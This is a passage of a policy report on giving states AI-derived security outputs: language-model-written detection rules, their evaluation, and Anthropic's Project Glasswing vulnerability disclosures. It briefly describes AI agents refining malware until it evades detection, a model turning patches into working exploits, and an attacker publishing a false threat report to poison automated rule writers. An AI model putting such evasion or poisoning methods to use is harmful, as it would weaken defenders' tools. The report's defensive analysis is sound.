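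The count is a poor measure of what a team can do, because ITU describes its index as an assessment of national commitments, and a government can commit to a team without giving it enough people. Comparable staffing figures are scarce, and the evidence from West Africa is qualitative. Governments there struggle to match private-sector salaries, and Shadowserver proposes filling the gap with university internships and temporary placements of private experts. Only five of the region's twelve countries have a national team in FIRST, so the others lack one of the usual ways to find help abroad.

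Shadowserver wants every national team in the region to assess itself with SIM3, a model that scores 44 aspects of a team's organisation, staff, tools and procedures from 0 to 4. In August 2026, ECOWAS (2026) brought 38 professionals to Togo to train as SIM3 auditors. SIM3 can show that a team has a written procedure for sending out alerts, but it does not measure how many alerts reach the owners of affected systems or how many owners fix the problem.

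A national response team could test whether its alerts work using the data it already receives. It could take one week's list of vulnerable machines, contact a random half of the owners, and contact the rest a fortnight later. Just before the second round, it would compare how many machines in each half were still vulnerable. The test would require little beyond staff time and a short delay for some owners. That delay would be hard to justify for flaws that attackers are already using but acceptable for less urgent ones. The result would also give a provider better evidence than a count of alerts sent.

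## Detection rules written by language models

An alert about one machine is no longer useful once the owner has repaired it, but security tools can keep applying a detection rule to new files, logs or traffic. Feeds have rarely supplied such rules. Only 0.09 per cent of the older public STIX indicators came with one, and writing a good rule takes an expert with time to test it. Large language models can now draft rules from written descriptions of attacks. A provider could send the finished rules to a state that has no access to the model, and the state could run them in its existing security tools.

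### From a threat report to a rule

YARA rules match files, Snort rules match network traffic, and Sigma rules describe suspicious log entries. A converter can translate a Sigma rule into the query language of whatever software the recipient uses to search its logs, which makes the format attractive for sharing between countries.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, a system that writes detection rules from reports written for people. Given a report on the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, for example, AutoSigma first extracts the programs, files, addresses and attack methods that the report mentions, then fills gaps from public references such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It splits the attack into single steps, such as planting a file or starting a command shell. For each step it finds the most similar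 rule in a public collection of more than 3,600 Sigma rules, and a language model uses that rule as a template for a new one. A second model criticises the draft, and the exchange repeats until the rule has valid syntax and fits the report.

Other systems start from the malicious software itself. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes rules from open-source packages in which attackers had hidden harmful code. The tool groups similar pieces of code, has a model draft a rule for each piece, and merges overlapping rules. It then tries to compile each rule and, if that fails, gives the model the error message to help it fix the rule.

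A rule that compiles may still match nothing, or match everything, so it also needs a test on data. *RulePilot* (2025) describes such a test for Splunk, the log-searching software. The researchers simulate attacks, load the resulting logs, run the generated rule as a search and compare what it finds with the entries the attacks produced.

A provider could skip the rules and have a model judge each suspicious file directly. In *Trident* (2026), Google's Gemini model did this using reports of how each program behaved. It recognised 96.2 per cent of the malware but also misclassified harmless programs as malicious. In one case, the researchers wrote a rule to detect the behaviour that had led the model to flag a program, then ran it on 7,006 harmless files. The rule matched 158 of them, which showed that the behaviour was weak evidence, something the researchers could not have measured from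 the model's verdict alone.

### One rule, too broad and too narrow

The following Sigma rule is invented, but security teams use many like it:

```yaml
title: Web server process starts a command shell
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\w3wp.exe'
    Image|endswith:
      - '\cmd.exe'
      - '\powershell.exe'
  condition: selection
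level: high
```

The program `w3wp.exe` runs websites on Microsoft's web server, including SharePoint sites. An intruder who breaks in through a website often uses the program to start a command shell, and the rule raises an alarm when that happens.

On some networks the rule is too broad. A legitimate web application may start a shell every few minutes, for example to convert uploaded documents, and each start would raise an alarm. An analyst could add a condition that the command must contain the name of the file planted in July 2025. This would remove almost all the false alarms but also most of the protection, because the next attacker can choose another name. Even the original rule misses an attack that runs entirely in the server's memory without starting a shell.

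The best correction is usually to exclude the one legitimate application by name, but only the recipient knows which application that is. The rule also produces no alerts on any of the recipient's servers that don't record which program started which.

A rule can be much broader than this. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the YARA format with a rule meant to match any text in Base64, a common way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A lot of harmless software contains such text.

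### Valid syntax is the easy part

When a second model criticised its work, AutoSigma wrote only valid rules from five reports on one Chinese hacking group, both with models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and with Llama 3.3. Without that criticism, about 85 per cent of the rules were valid. With Lily, a much smaller model, adding a critic raised the share of valid rules from 47.5 to 71.7 per cent across a larger set of reports.

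Validity is a poor guide to whether a rule will catch an attack. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) found that several general-purpose models wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic. They also trained a small model on 3,635 open-source Sigma rules, which raised its overall quality score from 4.61 to 8.17. The best general-purpose model scored 7.88.

Microsoft researchers ran a harder test, *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They attacked real but isolated systems and collected the logs, which also contained ordinary activity. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps, had to find the relevant threat report, explore the logs, try out queries and submit a working rule. The 50 tasks covered Linux computers, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Azure's service for running software containers.

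The best of 16 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The quality of the final detection accounts for 65 per cent of the score and the steps along the way for the rest, so the score is not a success rate. On detection alone, the model earned 0.372 of a possible 0.65, or 57 per cent. The average over all models was 0.585 on Linux and 0.282 in the cloud, where every task was hard and required combining several logs. When the researchers repeated the test, Claude models scored zero on some tasks.

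The newest OpenAI model in that comparison was GPT-5.2. Later in 2026, other researchers studying rule-writing used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to judge rules that a smaller model had written. Stronger models have appeared since, and none of these experiments had them write rules, so the published scores probably understate what a leading provider could now do.

### Against rules written by experts

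That study with GPT-5.6 Sol, *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (Meng, Le and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest comparison with human work. The researchers took 300 expert-written rules for Splunk, Snort and Elastic, another log-searching product, and described in words what each rule should detect. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrote new rules from those descriptions. The judge compared the rules in pairs, with their authorship hidden.

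The expert's rule came out ahead in all nine combinations of rule language and description. Based on the fitted scores, the judge would prefer the best AI method's rule about 27 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. If the model saw no example rules, that fell to about 4 per cent. The descriptions came from the experts' own rules, which favoured the experts, and the researchers did not run any rules on live data. The effect of examples is probably a sounder finding than the experts' lead. It means AI-written rules still rely on a library that people wrote, and *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) warns that even widely shared rules can be logically inconsistent or too broad.

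The email security company Sublime Security did test its AI system's rules on data. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) hid one expert-written rule at a time from the system, gave it a single malicious email that the hidden rule would have caught, and asked it to write its own rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails. The table shows five of the eleven rules and the total, which counts an email once for each rule that caught it.

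| Target of the rule | Expert rule: malicious emails caught | Expert rule: false alarms | AI rule: malicious emails caught | AI rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Phone scam in a PDF | 756 | 9 | 31 | 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Script hidden in an attached image | 276 | 0 | 239 | 0 |
| Message posing as the Coinbase exchange | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 |
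| All eleven rules | 3,345 | 66 | 740 | 16 |

The AI rules caught 22 per cent as much as the experts' rules. Bertiger and colleagues point out that the AI rules also raised many fewer false alarms, but this is mainly because they raised fewer alarms overall. About 98 per cent of alarms were correct for both sets of rules. The AI system saw one email, while the experts had drawn on years of them, so its rules may be narrow because of the set-up and not because of any limit of the model. The AI's Coinbase rule caught more than three times as much as the expert's, but raised eight times as many false alarms.

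Running the model cost between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule and averaged about $2.55. This is far less than an expert's time would cost, but it excludes the time of the employee who reviews each rule before use. The vendor tested its own product and did not name the model. The test used emails that people had submitted for analysis. These presumably contained more attacks than an ordinary inbox does, so both kinds of rule would be less precise in everyday use.

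### What a clean test can prove

Zhang and colleagues report that their 763 rules caught 91.8 per cent of the malicious packages, with a precision of 85.2 per cent. If both figures cover the whole collection of 1,633 malicious and 500 legitimate packages, the rules also flagged about 260 legitimate ones, or roughly half of the legitimate packages. The precision is high only because most of the collection was malicious. In a software library where one package in a thousand was malicious, the same rules would raise more than 500 false alarms for each malicious package they caught.

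*AutoPYara* (2026) describes an automatic rule generator that groups similar malware files. The paper reports false alarms on about 1 per cent of harmless files and states that a usable rule needs a rate close to zero. Trident's first filter was looser, keeping any rule that matched the sample it came from and was wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of the test files. That may suit a system that weighs many rules together, but a state that loaded such a rule into its own tools would get far too many alarms.

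A small test can't show that a rule's error rate is very low, even if the rule makes no mistakes. If a rule misfires on none of n harmless items, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 7,006 files, that is about one in 2,300. In the worked example at the beginning of this report, the rate had to be as low as one in 111,000 for even half the alarms to be real. To show that a rule meets that standard, a provider would have to run it on about 333,000 harmless events without a single false alarm. A large provider has that much data, but the events would come from its own customers.

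### Sending warnings to the sectors that need them

AI can also sort warnings, and recipients have asked for this. Users of the US government's feed wanted entries labelled by industry, and customers of commercial services preferred small, selective feeds. In the MISP community that Luxembourg's CIRCL runs for private companies, about 98 per cent of events have no sector label.

Wijitrisnanto, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *DisCTI*, trained a version of BERT, a small language model that Google published in 2018, to label events by sector. An event can belong to several sectors. They used 872 events that analysts had tagged, three-quarters for training and the rest for testing. Averaged over ten sectors, 92 per cent of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it assigned 86 per cent of those it should have.

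The paper also reports that 94.5 per cent of all yes-or-no decisions were correct, but a program that never assigned any label would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, because most events don't concern most sectors.

Wijitrisnanto and colleagues write that the system reduces alert fatigue, but they did not measure analysts' workload. Their results by sector do allow a rough estimate of how much reading it would save. The table assumes that each sector reads only what the program sends it from the 218 or so test events:

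| Sector | Events sent | Relevant events it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 50 | 3 |
| Finance | 62 | 11 |
| Government | 81 | 14 |
| Defence | 25 | 12 |

A hospital would have less than a quarter as much to read and miss almost nothing, but the defence ministry would miss a third of what concerned it. The researchers observe that missing a sector is usually worse than sending an unnecessary warning, so a sensible operator would lower the threshold for defence and send urgent warnings to everyone. The events that analysts tagged may also be the easier ones, so performance on the other 98 per cent could be worse. Routing cuts the number of irrelevant warnings but doesn't correct wrong ones, and a bad rule for hospitals will now reach every hospital.

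The first author works for Indonesia's national cyber agency, and the sectors follow Indonesian regulations with three additions. One of these, media, was added because the directorate responsible for information technology also handles the media, which a foreign provider would be unlikely to know. Indonesia also did not need a provider for this job, because training took about two hours on one modest graphics processor.

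### The US auditors' assessment

*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), from Congress's auditing agency, GAO, reviews the whole field using research literature, interviews and a meeting of experts. Defenders have used some kinds of AI for decades, and now use generative AI to search source code for flaws and read through large amounts of network data. GAO concludes that these tools have expanded what defenders can do.

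GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI in either attack or defence. The studies of rule-writing have the same problem. They variously score validity, similarity to a report, a judge's preference or emails caught, so a buyer could not use the scores to rank the systems. Experts also told GAO about poor data, high costs and a shortage of people with AI skills, and several named insufficient data sharing as a key problem.

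Attackers can also use AI. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine it until it escaped detection. If shared rules leak, an attacker can test against those too. A rule that describes behaviour would normally stay useful longer than a list of addresses, but this kind of automated testing could make it obsolete sooner.

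### Faster drafting, more rules

Drafting rules with language models should shorten the delay between a published report and a usable rule, but not the time before anyone notices the attack. AutoSigma needs a written account of an attack, and its scope excludes previously unknown attacks that nobody has described. For the hospital in the SharePoint case, most of the eleven days passed before Eye Security's first alarm, so writing the rule faster would have saved it little time. The total delay would fall much more if the provider's AI also found the attacks or the flaws, which is a separate ability.

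The old shortage of rules could easily become a surplus. AutoSigma wrote 22 to 28 rules per report on the Chinese group, while GPT-4o alone wrote six. At 25 rules each, 150 reports would yield more rules than the whole public Sigma collection. For Trident, Gemini wrote 13,998 rules, many of them duplicates, from 4,307 malware samples. If a state installed 3,600 rules and each raised one false alarm a week, the state would get more than 500 a day.

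Some of the extra rules may also be guesses. The OpenAI version of AutoSigma produced rules for 37 attack methods that the five reports did not mention, according to the paper's table. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count these as discoveries, since an attack may well have involved steps that the report left out. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, told their judge to mark down conditions that the description did not support. A recipient can't tell a good inference from an invention unless the provider labels which rules are based on observed activity.

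### Rules away from home

*MARS* (2026) tested a set of YARA rules, none written specifically for Linux programs, on 298 malicious Linux files, and 251 of the files matched no rule. A scoring system that combined these rules with some other signs flagged none of the malicious files but flagged 40 harmless ones. *MARS* attributes this to the rule set and not to Linux files as such, so a better set might do well.

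A state whose hospitals run unusual software could have the same experience with rules that passed every test at the provider. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that their results on Azure may not carry over to other companies' clouds or to production systems with far more data. Translating a Sigma rule for another product changes only the rule's query language. The recipient's logs may still lack a field that the rule needs, and attacks on the recipient may be rarer.

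The recipient can test each new rule before relying on it by running it over a month of its own stored logs, counting the matches and looking at a few. A rule with thousands of matches is almost certainly too broad for that network. If there are no matches, the rule may be excellent or may be searching for a field that the logs do not contain, so the recipient should also simulate the attack once and see whether an alarm appears. The logs can stay in the country, but many of the institutions that most need help do not keep a month of them.

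### Who checks the rules

At Sublime Security, a person reviews each AI-written rule. That works for dozens of rules. If each review took ten minutes, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to review the 13,998 rules that Gemini wrote.

AutoSigma uses another language model for much of the checking. When asked which of two rules better fitted a description, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with three security experts on 77 to 86 per cent of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 to 85 per cent. But a judge that sees only the description cannot detect that a ministry's payroll program behaves just like the attack. It may also miss a false description. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues assume that the reports they feed in are authentic, but an attacker could publish a convincing report that names a harmless program as malware and wait for automated systems to write rules against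 it.

GAO's policy options include validating the output of AI tools before and during deployment, requiring a person to authorise consequential actions, and keeping a predictable fallback in case the AI fails. A detection rule partly provides that fallback, because it gives the same result every time and keeps running if the provider's model breaks down or the provider withdraws. Validation and authorisation need people on the recipient's side, who must decide when a rule may block traffic rather than only raise an alarm.

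Those people could also use AI themselves. Davaslioglu and Kompella designed their small model to run locally, for analysts who cannot reach a model hosted elsewhere, and it could adapt a provider's rule to local logs. Its size, seven billion parameters, puts it far from the frontier. An agreement that barred a state from frontier development could permit such models, and the state would then need fewer corrections from the provider.

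## Project Glasswing and the reports sent to software maintainers

A detection rule catches only attacks that resemble ones already described. An AI system that reads a program's code can find flaws before attackers use them, and a fix then protects everyone who installs it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a large-scale search for such flaws using a model it was unwilling to release to the public. A limited group of organisations could use the model, and many others received only reports of its findings. The project is the largest case so far of people receiving an advanced model's security findings without access to the model.

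### Who could use the model

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is good at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that went unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times.

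Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic or a cloud company hosted the model for all of them, and they could use it to scan both their own code and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

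*Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea then said they had access, which the United States and Britain already had. In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

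CISA, the agency that runs the US indicator feed, had no access to Mythos at first, according to an April report cited in a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Latta's office (2026) published. The letter also mentions reports that unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's systems. A provider avoids this kind of leak by sending only findings.

Anthropic does not think a few hundred users are enough, and estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The company sells such tools, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the estimate still counts against relying on reports alone.

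For open-source software, Anthropic ran the scans itself and wrote to the maintainers, who look after a project's code and publish new versions. Many of them are volunteers.

### From a scan to an installed patch

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview worked out how to use the flaw to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

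A finding like this begins as a candidate, the model's claim that a flaw exists. Anthropic usually passes it to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw and independently estimates its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) says that the company labels AI findings as such, suggests a patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Anthropic sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them without the outside check.

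The maintainers decide whether they agree with a report, write and test a fix, and publish a new version. Anthropic normally aims to disclose a flaw after 90 days or once a patch is out, but waits about 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details, so that users have time to update. It aims for a fix within seven days if attackers are already using a critical flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to refer the case to an outside coordinator.

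The maker of a device that contains wolfSSL then has to build the new version into its own software, and the device's owner has to install the update. Anthropic's counts include the maintainers' patches but not these later steps. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* repeats the company's caution that a patch in the original project does not mean users have installed it.

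### Anthropic's count on 22 May

The first detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published six weeks after the launch. All the figures are the company's own, and the firms that checked the flaws were working for it. The model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real flaws, including 1,094 (62.4 per cent) that they also rated as high or critical.

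Nine in ten claims held up, but the model overstated the danger of nearly 500 real flaws. A maintainer who used its ratings to decide what to fix first would have put some minor problems ahead of major ones. The remaining 4,450 claims may hold up less well if the reviewers started with the most convincing ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" flaws include those that somebody had already reported and those that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

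By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75 of them. The severity rating for 175 of the 530 came from the model alone. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws already patched, so it probably understates how long the rest will take.

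Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, many of the reports were still within the 90-day window, so more patches should follow. Second, some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic has to find those patches by scanning for them with Claude, so it had probably missed some. Third, the reports added to the work of people who already had too much to do.

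### Five months later

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, last updated on 2 November. A mailing-list post in May by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the earlier counts and pointed out that "disclosed" means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The table covers flaws of every severity:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
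|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. That is still low, and the recency of the reports no longer explains much of it. All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were past the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60 per cent of them would still have been open in November. This calculation is rough because Anthropic has since excluded many duplicates from its count, and maintainers will never fix some of the other flaws.

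Unannounced patches may account for part of the gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. There is better evidence that maintainers were overloaded. They had replied to 3,635 of the reports, or 71 per cent, but at least 3,000 of the flaws in those reports had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Most of the earlier warnings to website owners never reached anyone, whereas Anthropic mostly reached the right people, who still didn't have time to make the repairs.

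Anthropic's own process has a second queue. Reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 flaws by November, but the company had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports, and it says limited capacity holds back the rest. It sent another 3,225 reports without an independent check, and these may include false positives.

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of the first 60 days. Applying the same method to the figures since then gives more than four years. Between May and November the list grew by about 91 candidates a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 and maintainers patched about three. Some of that growth may come from wider counting, since the November total includes several Claude models, and many candidates will not warrant a report. Even so, the list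 is growing much faster than maintainers are patching what is on it.

Anthropic changed its approach in October, when *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which offers regular free scans to projects that sign up. The announcement named human checking as the bottleneck. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* states that nobody reviews the scanner's reports before they go out, but that each includes a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed patch. In a trial on 97 serious findings, human reviewers confirmed 85, found 11 to be duplicates and rejected one. At that rate a maintainer would waste time on about one report in eight. Skipping human review should shorten Anthropic's queue, but maintainers still have to read the reports and test the patches.

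On the day it launched the scanner, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Doubts about what the findings are worth

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch a public relations success and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He found something "fishy" in data that included so few patches, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

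His objection to the secrecy is fair, though Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed. His claim about the model is weaker, because he offers no comparison of his own and would need the missing data to make one. Anthropic's update includes some evidence against this claim. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. However, the two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

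Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. Each entry starts as a hash of the details, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not altered them. In June the ledger gave details of only 27 repaired flaws, although the dashboard counted 88 advisories. Ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In several cases the patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report, and another company had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic still counts these as real flaws, although reporting them did not improve anyone's security.

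Some of this has improved. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the public list included a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had noticed was missing. The number of flaws that were both real and new to their maintainers would measure the reports' value better than the percentage confirmed, but it is still unknown.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that an effort to find flaws will probably fail if it ignores whether projects can respond. The lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, said that the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. The Atlantic Council also points to attacks in which intruders take over a maintainer's account and publish malicious versions. Flaw reports would not prevent these attacks, because they don't depend on a flaw in the code.

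AI and cloud companies, including Anthropic, had put $12.5 million into grants to help maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. At the Glasswing launch, Anthropic also announced $4 million in donations to open-source groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Participants can also use the credits to write fixes, but volunteers who had only the reports could not use them.

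### Owners who ran a tool on their own code

According to the May update, business customers fixed flaws much faster than the open-source effort did. They used Claude Security, a scanning tool, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. By the same date, Anthropic knew of 97 patches of any severity in the open-source effort. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy and that was less skilled than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated flaws.

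Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool that scans a company's code, checks what it finds and drafts a patch, which an engineer inspects and approves or rejects. The engineer can schedule repeat scans, and nobody has to contact a stranger about a flaw or agree on when to publish it.

This suggests that having access to the tool matters. A company that has it can search the code it worries about most, and the person who sees a finding can fix the flaw the same day. A maintainer who receives a report cannot choose what the provider scans or when the report arrives.

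But those customers also owned the code, which Anthropic says is a large part of the explanation. They had paid engineers, had chosen to look for flaws that month, and didn't need a volunteer's agreement to change anything. If Anthropic had emailed the same findings and draft patches to the same engineers, the engineers might have fixed the flaws just as quickly. Mozilla's record shows that open-source code can be repaired quickly, but Mozilla had both the model and paid staff, so its record doesn't separate their effects.

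The figure of 2,100 is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how many flaws the tool found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. Customers fixed 70 per cent of the flaws if the tool found 3,000, but only about 4 per cent if it found 50,000. The May update also omits how many of the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners had found in their own software were fixed. Those partners had Mythos and owned much of the code, so their repair rate would be more informative than either of the published numbers.

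Anthropic could use OSS Scanner to test this by letting a random half of the projects that sign up run the model themselves and sending the other half the same kind of findings and patches as reports. If both halves repaired flaws equally fast, access to the model would matter less than having someone with time to make the repairs.

Whether a state can make do with a report instead of the model depends on whose software is at risk. A tax ministry that wrote its own filing system could fix a flaw from a good report, as a business would. It would have to show the provider its source code, but hosted access would require that too, since the model runs on the provider's servers. If the flaw is in software that the ministry bought from a foreign company, only the company can repair it, and having the model would mostly help the ministry find a temporary workaround.

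### The rule on passing findings on

ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes that Anthropic originally said it would share the partners' findings itself, which suggested that they could not publish any. If so, one company would have had to wait for Anthropic before warning another.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter that a non-disclosure agreement barred participants from telling other organisations about critical flaws. He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. His office reprinted the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

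Anthropic described the restriction differently. According to CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, a spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. The contracts did contain confidentiality terms, which the partners had asked for because they were handing over sensitive findings and feared that attackers would single them out. The fear was reasonable, since an intruder could use a list of a company's unrepaired flaws to decide where to attack.

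In mid-May, Anthropic began telling participants that they could generally say they were taking part. It also told them they could share findings, tools, code and good practice as they saw fit with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

The change removed the ban on sharing but did not require anyone to share. The companies that had asked for secrecy still had the same reasons to want it, and permission to share had already produced few contributions to the US indicator feed. Neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have published a count of warnings passed on under the new rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* suggested that the change could lead to more discussion with hospitals, whose leaders were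 still hoping to join the programme themselves.

### What reached everyone else

The clearest benefit to outsiders has come through public advisories and fixes. *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, passes on a list of sixteen affected products, including wolfSSL and the web server NGINX. By November Anthropic's public list also included a serious flaw in DHIS2, which many health ministries in poorer countries use to manage their data. A ministry that installs a fix for that flaw gets the same protection from it as one with access to Mythos.

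The list also had entries for Suricata and ClamAV, free programs that search network traffic and files for signs of attack. Security teams with little money often depend on such programs, and attackers could use a flaw in one to break into the systems it protects.

A public fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could do this with flaws that the software's owners had already disclosed, and gave the results to Axios. The model used 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows to crash a computer. It built eight different working exploits from them, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It built another eight from 18 Firefox patches. The Atlantic Council puts the cost at roughly $2,000 per exploit.

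Anthropic's 45-day wait keeps the technical details private, but attackers can still study the patch. If they get models as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic expected within six to twelve months of June, they could write an exploit in an afternoon. Many organisations take months to install a patch and could be exposed to that exploit the whole time.

Before a patch comes out, a provider could tell a national response team which product is affected and how to protect it temporarily, without describing the flaw, much as Shadowserver did for Palo Alto Networks firewalls. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

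## Offering outputs to states in exchange for restraint

Project Glasswing gave governments access to a model without asking them to change their AI policy. Several published proposals would instead offer the benefits of AI in exchange for restraint or strict regulation. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft article on technology races, describes the bargain as "some technology sharing in return for some restraint". Most would offer access to AI systems, computing power or money, and few mention warnings.

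### What each proposal would hand over

Proposals of this kind usually follow a nuclear model. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower promised to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this approach to AI. Member states would hold frontier systems in their territory to common safety standards, share the benefits, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Each recipient could choose from benefits including subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Recipients would mainly be offered hosted access. The restraint required is fairly mild, because members could go on developing frontier AI that met the standards.

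*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) describes a harder trade between rivals. The United States could give a competitor narrow AI models that are useful mainly for defence, in exchange for a credible commitment to stop certain high-risk development. Allies could get monitored access to private frontier models if they helped keep weaponised AI from spreading. The paper's long list of possible benefits also includes intelligence from counter-terrorism work and "cybersecurity assistance", though it doesn't specify what form the assistance would take. The intelligence would be an output, since the recipient would get the conclusions without the systems behind them.

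Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the benefits that could be shared into development resources, access to AI systems, and a share of the profits. They suggest tying these benefits to participation in safety agreements. They also suggest sharing AI that has defensive cyber capabilities, because an attack stopped in one country cannot spread to another. This would mean sharing access or models, but the precedent they cite involves sharing outputs. The United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, but does not give them the sensors that produce the data.

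Two other works give reasons to doubt that such offers would serve the weaker party well. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that the rivalry between the United States and China shapes where AI's benefits go. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the European Union. It warns that states relying on American or Chinese systems risk data theft, restricted service and selectively withheld capabilities.

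*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent plan for sharing warnings about AI itself, calling for an AI Threat Fusion Center in the United States. Intelligence agencies would give AI companies classified information about hostile actors, and the companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and findings about what their models can do. Each side would share outputs, although the centre would also run classified tests on the models. Hersman would start with biological threats because cybersecurity already has ways to share information.

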